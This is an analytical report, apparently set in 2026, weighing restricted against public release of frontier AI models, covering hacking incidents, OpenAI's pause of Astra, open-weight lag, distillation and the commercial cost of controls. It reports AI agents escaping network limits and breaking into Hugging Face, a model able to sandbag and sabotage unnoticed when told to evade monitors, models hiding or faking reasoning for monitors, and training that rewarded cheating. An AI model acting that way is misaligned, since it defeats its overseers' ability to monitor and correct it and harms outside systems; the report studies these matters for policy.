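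Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A search of the company's transcripts, including 9.2 million that Claude reviewed, found nothing else as severe. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports Meta's incident.

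| Test | Internet access | Safeguards against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Limited, but agents got around the limits | Reduced |
| AISI's simulated networks | Open on purpose | Classifiers off |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | Off |
| Meta's model in development | Open through a testing company's mistake | Not disclosed |

Only the OpenAI agents had to break through restrictions. In the other cases people had left access open, which suggests that fairly ordinary precautions would have prevented much of the trouble. AISI now plans tighter network controls and live monitoring. It also warns that harm may come from agents in internal research or privileged-access settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

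### Astra's pause and release

OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra as well as the public's. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it, and it paused the internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on 18 August.

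In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. In July, by comparison, agents had used their rebuilt message board for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

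OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the pause. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported that businesses got it first. Several conditions came with the release:

- OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.
- Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals.
- The monitor for unauthorised actions covers all customers' use of Astra with tools.

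The test results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and never pursued the decoy targets. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. This doesn't show that Astra evades monitors uninstructed, but OpenAI also found it less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A good test score means less if the model can hide what it is doing. The monitor that OpenAI made a condition of release is also less dependable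 on Astra than it would have been on Sol.

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release the next Astra model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports keeping the model from customers, but a company also has to decide whether its own staff should use it.

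### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to doubt that the strongest models would ever be fit for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false version of it to satisfy human monitors.

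Anonymous accounts can't show how many employees hold this view, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI's published findings on Astra make the claim about hidden reasoning more plausible.

The sources described disagreement over what to do. Some researchers think the problems have a technical solution, so the companies could release the models once they find it. Another option is to keep the best models inside the companies permanently and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Other people want to stop training new models.

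Permanent internal use would turn a temporary gap between insiders and the public into a lasting one. It also seems a poor answer to the employees' main complaint, that the models are hard to control inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and in these statements neither company commits to a limit that would resolve that fear.

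### Fewer users, fewer attackers

Keeping a model inside the company still greatly reduces the number of people who can misuse it. If 10 million people would use a public model and one in a million of them wants it for a serious attack, release would give it to 10 attackers. At the same rate, a company with 5,000 employees would expect 0.005 attackers among them, and it has interviewed and can supervise every employee.

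Now suppose the company launches 20,000 agents in an evaluation and one in 10,000 takes harmful action outside its task. That is two agents, whether or not the public can use the model. Restriction reduces the expected number of attackers by a factor of 2,000 but does not change the number of these agents in the evaluation. Release would add customers' agents to the total, so restriction does prevent some unauthorised action, but only outside the company.

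If a model could help a single person make a biological weapon, reducing the number of potential attackers is enough reason to restrict access. The case for restriction is weaker if the model's main danger is acting without permission, because the developer has to fix the controls and training before anyone uses the model heavily, including its own researchers.

The gap argument and the case for restriction are therefore compatible in the short term. A company could withhold a model from the public, strictly limit how its own staff use it, and tell outsiders what the model can do. Embedded evaluators could help inform outsiders, although a few people's findings are a poor substitute for wide experience of the model.

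### Slowing development

Slowing development addresses both problems, because a model that hasn't been trained can't help attackers or act on its own. It also keeps the gap between insiders and the public small, because neither group has the model during the delay.

OpenAI's training pauses over the summer were a partial test of whether holding back a model makes it safer. The company stopped *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. The delay gave it time to strengthen the environments in which agents had been escaping their limits. It is less clear whether a few weeks were enough to correct the training that had rewarded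 agents for cheating.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies nonetheless signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, interprets "pacing" as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because a company is forced to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. This is sensible, but it lets a company decide that it has already taken enough time. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the outcome will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

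Academics who commented on the withheld Astra model were also divided. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford saw momentum for a slowdown but said developers need to work out how to use a pause and how outsiders would evaluate the systems without companies capturing the process. Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment while research into the risks continues. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought talk of slowing down distracts from regulation, and called for governments to set enforceable limits.

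The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That ability would be useful in an emergency, but OpenAI could already stop its agents in July. It didn't stop them for days because the people with the authority to do so didn't know what the agents were doing.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist made the most ambitious proposal, which was to set industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the publication the most important thing OpenAI had put out in a while. Such limits would ease a company's fear that it would lose its lead if it slowed down alone, but only if its competitors accepted them and each company could check that the others were complying.

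## Rival developers and downloadable models

A developer's controls and restrictions apply only to its own models. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model for anyone to download, attackers can use that one instead. Either policy therefore protects the public only while the developer's models are more capable than the best downloadable ones.

### Why downloading defeats both policies

When someone runs a downloaded model, the developer can't screen requests with its classifiers, review traffic or close accounts. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which users can often undo. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

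A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to cut off users who misuse it. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the US government. Working with Microsoft, it had cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models themselves without dealing with OpenAI.

Licences are a weak substitute for technical control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence forbade it. The paper adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by retraining it for harmless work.

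GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how little protection a downloadable model may have. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it can guarantee the screening and monitoring only where it runs the model itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

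Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government test found a similar weakness in the previous version. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. CAISI used only prompts, without retraining the model, so an attacker could get at least as much from it as CAISI did.

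### How far open models trail in general

Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index designed to compare models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

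The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It calculated the gap for every day of that period, so the average includes the waits between open releases. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly resampled its test scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete.

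The true gap is probably larger, because all these comparisons leave out models that companies keep private. Epoch also notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

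### Hacking and biology

A model can be slightly behind in general capability but much further behind in hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July. But when CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it on a simulated corporate network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. In a test of writing exploits, The Decoder reported, it gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in 20.

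AISI uses two kinds of test to estimate the lag. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a 32-step attack alone, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the table, the result for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's index of hacking ability, and the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

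| Open model | Level it matched | Lag | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | AISI's short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI's short tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | AISI's simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months | Epoch's hacking index |
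| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months | Three new AISI networks |

A reasonable estimate of the lag for late 2026 is therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. AISI gives its results on simulated networks less weight than its results on short tasks because it has only a few of those networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than it measured. The networks in its July tests had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

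The lag in biology is harder to estimate in months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. On a public test of olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Claude Mythos Preview 83.0%. That gap is much narrower than the one in exploit writing, where they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. But olympiad scores are weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through dangerous laboratory work. The hacking estimates can't be applied to biology either, because lags differ by skill. On a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, for instance, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months.

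### A six-month hold against a four-month lag

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a new hacking ability and plans to restrict it for six months, but an open model matches it after four.

| Month | The developer's model | Best open model | Who can use the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes to chosen partners | Lacks the ability | The developer and its partners |
| 4 | Still restricted | Matches it | Anyone with suitable hardware |
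| 6 | Goes to the public with controls | May have improved further | Anyone with suitable hardware |

The six-month hold keeps the ability from attackers for at most four months. In the last two months, the public still can't use the developer's model, although attackers have an equivalent without its controls. In general, a hold protects for the length of the hold or the lag, whichever is shorter. With a seven-month lag, the whole six-month hold would protect, but with a two-month lag, only a third of it would.

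Runtime controls on a public model have the same limit. A classifier that blocks exploit writing protects people until month 4, after which an attacker can switch to the open model instead of looking for a jailbreak. Switching may also save money. At list prices, AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a weaker attacker, but $85 would pay for about 71 attempts with it.

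Mythos Preview gives a rough check on this timeline. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived. The head start, or adaptation buffer, had lasted less than six months. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 is only one such model, which is still enough for attackers.

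A developer can usefully restrict a given ability only until open models match it, but each new model can start a new lead. A developer that always restricts the newest hacking abilities of its models, and relaxes the limits as open models catch up, could keep attackers several months behind indefinitely.

### Distillation

The four-month lag in the example may depend on what the leading developer does, because a rival can shorten it by distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's answers. The rival then learns from worked solutions that the leader may have needed expensive research and training to produce. The rival still needs computing power and a capable model to start from.

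Wide access makes distillation easier because a rival can open ordinary accounts and spread its questions across them. Limiting access to 50 partners gives it far fewer opportunities. Suppose a rival would take eight months to match a model through its own research, but only four if it could train on the model's answers. If the leader releases at once, the rival's downloadable version arrives in month 4. If the leader waits six months, the rival has to work alone during that time and its version arrives in month 7 or 8, so the delay protects for all six months.

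A lag measured when the leading models were public may therefore understate what a restriction can achieve. The evidence from Mythos Preview is inconclusive. An open model seems to have caught up with it about as quickly as others have with public models, which suggests that restriction made little difference. However, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, and AISI counts that model's jump in hacking ability among the largest it has seen. A rival could have learned from GPT-5.5 without access to Mythos Preview.

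Runtime controls can slow distillation too. Fable's classifiers block attempts to extract its private reasoning, which would be especially useful training material. They also block answers about hacking, which keeps those answers out of a rival's training data. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed so far in writing exploits. That would make sense if Moonshot could copy general skills but not the blocked ones. Or Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

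### "Others will release anyway"

Developers who want to release a risky model can point to their competitors. The argument has three premises:

1. Another developer will soon have an equally capable model.
2. It will release that model without effective controls, whatever the leader does.
3. After that, the leader's model gives attackers nothing extra.

If all three are true, withholding a useful model deprives the public of it and protects hardly anyone. The argument is strongest once the rival has released its model, or when weaker public models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found with the flaws in the Amazon report.

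Before a rival releases an equivalent model, most of the disagreement is about how soon that release will come and how likely it is. A four-month delay gives software owners time to repair flaws even if the release is certain, and it usually isn't. If there were an 80% chance that a rival would release an equivalent model this year, holding back would still have a 20% chance of keeping the ability from attackers for the year.

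A company that releases a model because rivals are close behind may help them catch up. The release gives rivals answers to train on, shows them which abilities are within reach, and puts commercial pressure on them to respond. Two companies could even release their models because each fears the other will, when both would have preferred to wait.

Rivals' behaviour can also change. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as a reason. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

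These steps count against the claim that rivals will release their models whatever happens, but they don't seem to have achieved much. Z.ai published the weights anyway, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, even though Moonshot had removed hacking examples from its training data. Moonshot may have removed too few, or a model that is very good at programming may not need many.

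The third premise is false whenever the leader's model is better. In July GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking, but its exploit-writing score was well under half of Mythos Preview's, so its release was no reason to release Mythos Preview without safeguards. Even a sound version of the argument would support only a hosted release with controls, which lets defenders use the model and the developer withdraw it.

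### Open release by default

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers should be free to publish powerful models' weights unless there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, everyone would have to rent essential technology from a few companies. With the weights, outsiders can examine a model for hidden faults, adapt it to local needs and run it without sending private data to its developer. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who can diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone.

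AI Frontiers accepts that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it. It argues that other people can prevent harm too. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders. These checks work well against fraud that has to pass through a bank, but less well against an attack on a hospital that hasn't updated its software.

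The argument also relied on the judgment that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That judgment was easier to defend in 2025 than after Mythos Preview's results in April 2026. The principle can still hold, since it allows restrictions when the evidence is strong, and the evidence for hacking is now much stronger.

Open models can help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The company's chief, Clem Delangue, expects systems that stop one attack to stop many more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both views are plausible because Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack, which most hospitals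 lack.

### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues want developers to release weights only when credible evidence shows that they can manage the risks, with tighter limits on more dangerous models. They reject the choice between open and closed. In their view, the absence of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, because nobody can take back a released model after discovering what it can do.

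A useful test of such a scheme must include what users might do to the model. In 2024, OpenAI proposed that developers retrain an open model as an attacker might and then measure the result. If the risk is still severe, the developer may have to rely on preparing society before release, for example by giving infrastructure operators early access.

A simpler rule would allow open release of any model well behind the best closed ones. OpenAI followed something like it in August 2025, when it published the weights of GPT-OSS partly because the model trailed its own GPT-5. But the rule treats a closed model's abilities as if attackers already had them, when the comparison should be with what attackers can actually use. GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models, yet Fasano and colleagues judged that it significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, because the better models had working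 safeguards.

Any tiered scheme also has to cover the developers who matter most. The best open models are Chinese, so a strict American or European rule could mainly hold back models that are already behind. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open ones so far. Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

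### From open models to closed ones

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments' worries about open models to spread to closed ones. Officials first ask whether users can train out an open model's safeguards. They can then ask whether a rival could distil a hosted model, whether a customer could jailbreak it, and whether a spy could steal its weights. Companies can honestly reply only that these things are difficult or would take time, and Leicht doubts this will satisfy an intelligence agency. The order against Fable 5 and the vetting of GPT-5.6's customers are early signs of government control. Leicht thinks governments could make it last, because advanced AI depends on chips and data centres they can monitor.

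The prediction may give too little weight to a developer's ability to respond. In June the US government lifted its order after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a remedy that isn't available for weights already on other people's computers. That gives officials a reason to keep treating hosted and downloadable models differently. But if a distilled copy of a hosted model became an open model within months, the difference would shrink, and officials would find restricting access to the original more attractive.

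Leicht thinks much of the security concern is justified but fears that secret decisions will concentrate power in a few agencies. Leicht's proposed remedies include passing a law soon and giving outside evaluators real authority. For open models, Leicht suggests research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that users can't easily train the dangerous ones back in. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that leaving out some of the hacking data is not enough.

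## The commercial comparison

A developer that restricts a model gives up most of the sales it could have made, while one that releases it widely has to pay for controls and persuade customers to accept them. Anthropic offers the best evidence on both policies because it has sold closely related models under each and has published financial accounts since it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026.

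### Prices and volume

AI companies charge by the token, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Quartz (2026) reported the price of Claude Mythos Preview, and Nolan reported the prices of the models that followed it.

| Model | Who could buy it | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Chosen partners | $25 | $125 |
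| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | $10 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | Anyone | $10 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anyone | $5 | $25 |

Anthropic has to sell two and a half times as many tokens at Fable's price as at the Preview's to bring in the same revenue, and more than that to make the same profit. If a million input tokens cost $5 to process, Anthropic would make $20 on them at the Preview's price and $5 at Fable's, so it would have to sell four times as many.

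Wide release should manage that easily. About 200 organisations were in Project Glasswing by June, and Anthropic had offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, so some of them paid little or nothing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September.

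Mythos 5 is also restricted but costs the same as Fable 5, so restriction alone doesn't explain the Preview's high price. Competition also affects prices. Axios reported that Anthropic kept Fable 5's basic price for Fable 5.1 but charges 75% less for rereading text the model has already processed. Anthropic estimated that this would save 25% on typical work and up to about 45% on long agent tasks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* attributes the pressure on prices to open models and to Google, OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

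### Scarce computing power and the charge of marketing

A company can sell more tokens only if it has the processors to produce them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to require subscribers to buy extra credits for the model from 23 June and to put it back into their plans once capacity allowed, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. This spending was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million.

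A developer with limited computing capacity has a commercial reason to restrict access. If it can process only a trillion input tokens a month, it earns $25 million by selling them all at the Preview's price and $10 million at Fable's. It can also describe the restriction as a safety measure, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether safety or revenue mattered more.

Schneier charged that "too dangerous to release" was publicity in the case of Project Glasswing. If Anthropic couldn't have served the public anyway, it is a weak reply that no company would give up large sales for a few weeks of headlines. The rationing of Fable suggests that capacity was tight in June, and it may have been tight in April as well.

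As Nolan pointed out, Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares. The timing doesn't help Anthropic's case, but a model can be both dangerous and good publicity. The large gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessor in writing exploits is better evidence about the danger than the timing of the company's filings and releases.

### What controls cost

Running the controls takes computing power. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing a model needed, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring for Astra added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. At those rates, a developer with a $100 million computing bill would pay roughly $20 million more. Designs that need less computing, such as Anthropic's two-stage system, should reduce this expense.

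Blocked work is probably a bigger problem for customers. Anthropic reported at launch that an average of under 5% of sessions triggered a fallback, but the rate could be very different in any one industry. If security and biology firms accounted for only 3% of Fable's sessions, all of their sessions could fall back and the average could still be under 5%.

| Users | Sessions | Fallback rate | Sessions with a fallback |
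|---|---|---|---|
| Security firms | 20,000 | 70% | 14,000 |
| Biology firms | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 2% | 19,400 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 4.2% | 42,400 |

These rates are invented, but they are consistent with Anthropic's figure. A group that makes up 4% of sessions could get a fallback every time without pushing the average above 5%, as long as other users rarely triggered the classifiers. The security firms in the example would have little reason to pay for Fable, because they would mostly get answers from Opus 4.8, which they could buy directly for half the price.

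Counting by session also hides the effect on long tasks. If each harmless request had a 0.5% chance of triggering a classifier, a single question would almost always get through, but an agent that made 200 requests overnight would have a 63% chance of at least one block. In the morning, an engineer might find that a weaker model had finished the job, or that the job was unfinished. Anthropic told Nolan that customers should give Fable their most challenging work, where such interruptions are most likely and most disruptive.

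### The 30-day retention rule

Many businesses buy AI under *zero data retention* terms, which bar the supplier from keeping their requests and the model's answers. A law firm, for instance, may have promised clients that no outside company will store their documents. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic overrode these terms for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps traffic to these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Staff can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. Ordinary consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

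Companies that resell Claude had to pass the rule on to their customers.

| Platform | What a customer with zero-retention terms had to do |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | An administrator had to turn Fable on and thereby accept retention; other Claude models kept the old terms |
| Amazon Bedrock | Turn retention on; the stored data stays in Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud | Turn retention on; the stored data stays in Google's cloud |
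| Microsoft Foundry | Set up a separate Azure subscription for these models |

GitHub (2026) left Fable off by default for business customers, so nobody accepted the new terms by accident. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was more cautious about its own data, even while it sold the model to customers. Techyes' *Microsoft claude fable 5 restricted internally* (2026), a copy of a Verge report, described how Microsoft kept employees from using Fable in its internal versions of Copilot while its lawyers studied the rule. They worried about customer data and confidential information, some of which Anthropic could keep for up to two years if its systems flagged it.

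Anthropic's rivals didn't impose a similar rule, and GitHub has a zero-retention agreement with OpenAI. Constellation Research called the policy "a big unforced error". Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

Twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored traffic in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in fields such as banking, healthcare and law. Until the scheme was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without data retention. GitHub (2026) told its customers that this exemption would last until the end of the year, after which they would have to adopt the new scheme. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your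 data* that Anthropic opened a public beta in November.

This episode shows clearly how customers can change a runtime control. Anthropic had justified storing traffic as a way to find the most sophisticated misuse, then exempted some businesses from storage for months. Abdullahi (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that even under the permanent scheme, customers investigate the alerts themselves.

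The revenue lost to the rule is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes some of the slowdown to Fable's retention problems, but also mentions unpopular Opus models, strong competition from Astra and possibly a seasonal dip.

### Losing a model overnight

A business that builds on a hosted model can lose access to it without warning. The June export-control order cut off every Fable 5 customer, including American companies with no foreign staff, for almost three weeks.

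*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes some of the work the suspension caused. Companies had to find every internal tool that could call either model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest version. They also had to check whether foreign employees could reach the models indirectly, for example through a sales platform. Even switching to Opus 4.8 might require a new review of customer contracts and data rules.

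The suspension doesn't stand out in Anthropic's accounts. It fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled to $11.6 billion. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it, and those who switched to Opus 4.8 were still paying Anthropic. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would do far more damage.

Investors had more reason to worry, since a government had shown that it could switch off Anthropic's best product. Fortune (2026) noted that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the order might make a share sale less attractive. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Anthropic went ahead with its public filing in October. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns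 govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that these could seriously harm its reputation.

Restricted deployment doesn't remove this risk, because the order covered Mythos 5 as well, but it limits the number of businesses affected. A three-week wait is also easier for a partner that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software than for a company whose product uses Fable to answer customers.

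Customers can reduce the harm from a suspension by using several suppliers, but this also makes them easier for a rival to win. In June, months after its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude began, the US Department of War announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026).

### Lawsuits under each policy

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety (ABC 10 News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking proper safeguards and obstructing the state's investigations into its agents' hacking, which included the break-in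 at Hugging Face (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

On 1 June, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The case is about ChatGPT, which is available to the public. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes an 83-page complaint alleging that ChatGPT can harm its users and that OpenAI failed to make the dangers clear.

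If the allegations are true, keeping ChatGPT from the public would have prevented the harm in Florida's case. It wouldn't have prevented the break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and mainly involved a model that no customer could use. A developer that restricts a model is therefore less likely to be sued by users, but it may still be liable to outsiders whose systems the model attacks.

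The charge of deceptive safety claims matters to any company that sells a model on the strength of its controls. If the company advertises that it monitors every request, a court can ask whether it did. Evidence checked by outsiders would help the company defend itself. If it exaggerated how much it monitors, it might have been better off promising less.

### Whether buyers pay for controls

How much a buyer will pay for a control probably depends on whom it protects. A policy engine that stops an agent from emailing customer records to the wrong person saves the buyer from an expensive mistake, so the buyer has good reason to pay for it. A classifier that stops someone from writing ransomware mainly protects people other than the buyer, who has to accept some false positives and loss of privacy for little benefit.

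Behaviour in 2026 mostly fits this. Anthropic sells Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, at the same price as the public model, Fable 5, and customers go through vetting to avoid Fable 5's safeguards. Business customers also objected to the retention rule, although Anthropic argued that monitoring would help detect thieves who had stolen those customers' passwords. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* listed retention, model downgrades and premium pricing as changes that immediately affect security teams.

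The customers who helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards were willing to accept some monitoring. But they had to accept it to use Fable after the exemption, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would have paid for it separately. Their main demand was control over their own data.

Microsoft's refusal to let its staff use Fable is stronger evidence of what buyers want than a survey by a company that sells AI security, because Microsoft gave up a useful tool. Similarly, contracts in which a customer paid more for attested controls would be good evidence of demand for verification. Lower insurance premiums for businesses with such controls would be even better evidence, because the insurer would lose money if the controls didn't work and so would have a reason to check them that a satisfied customer lacks.

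### Cheap Chinese models

Customers who dislike the price, the blocks or the retention rule can run a downloaded model on their own machines. Nobody else needs to see their data, and no government order to an American developer can switch the model off.

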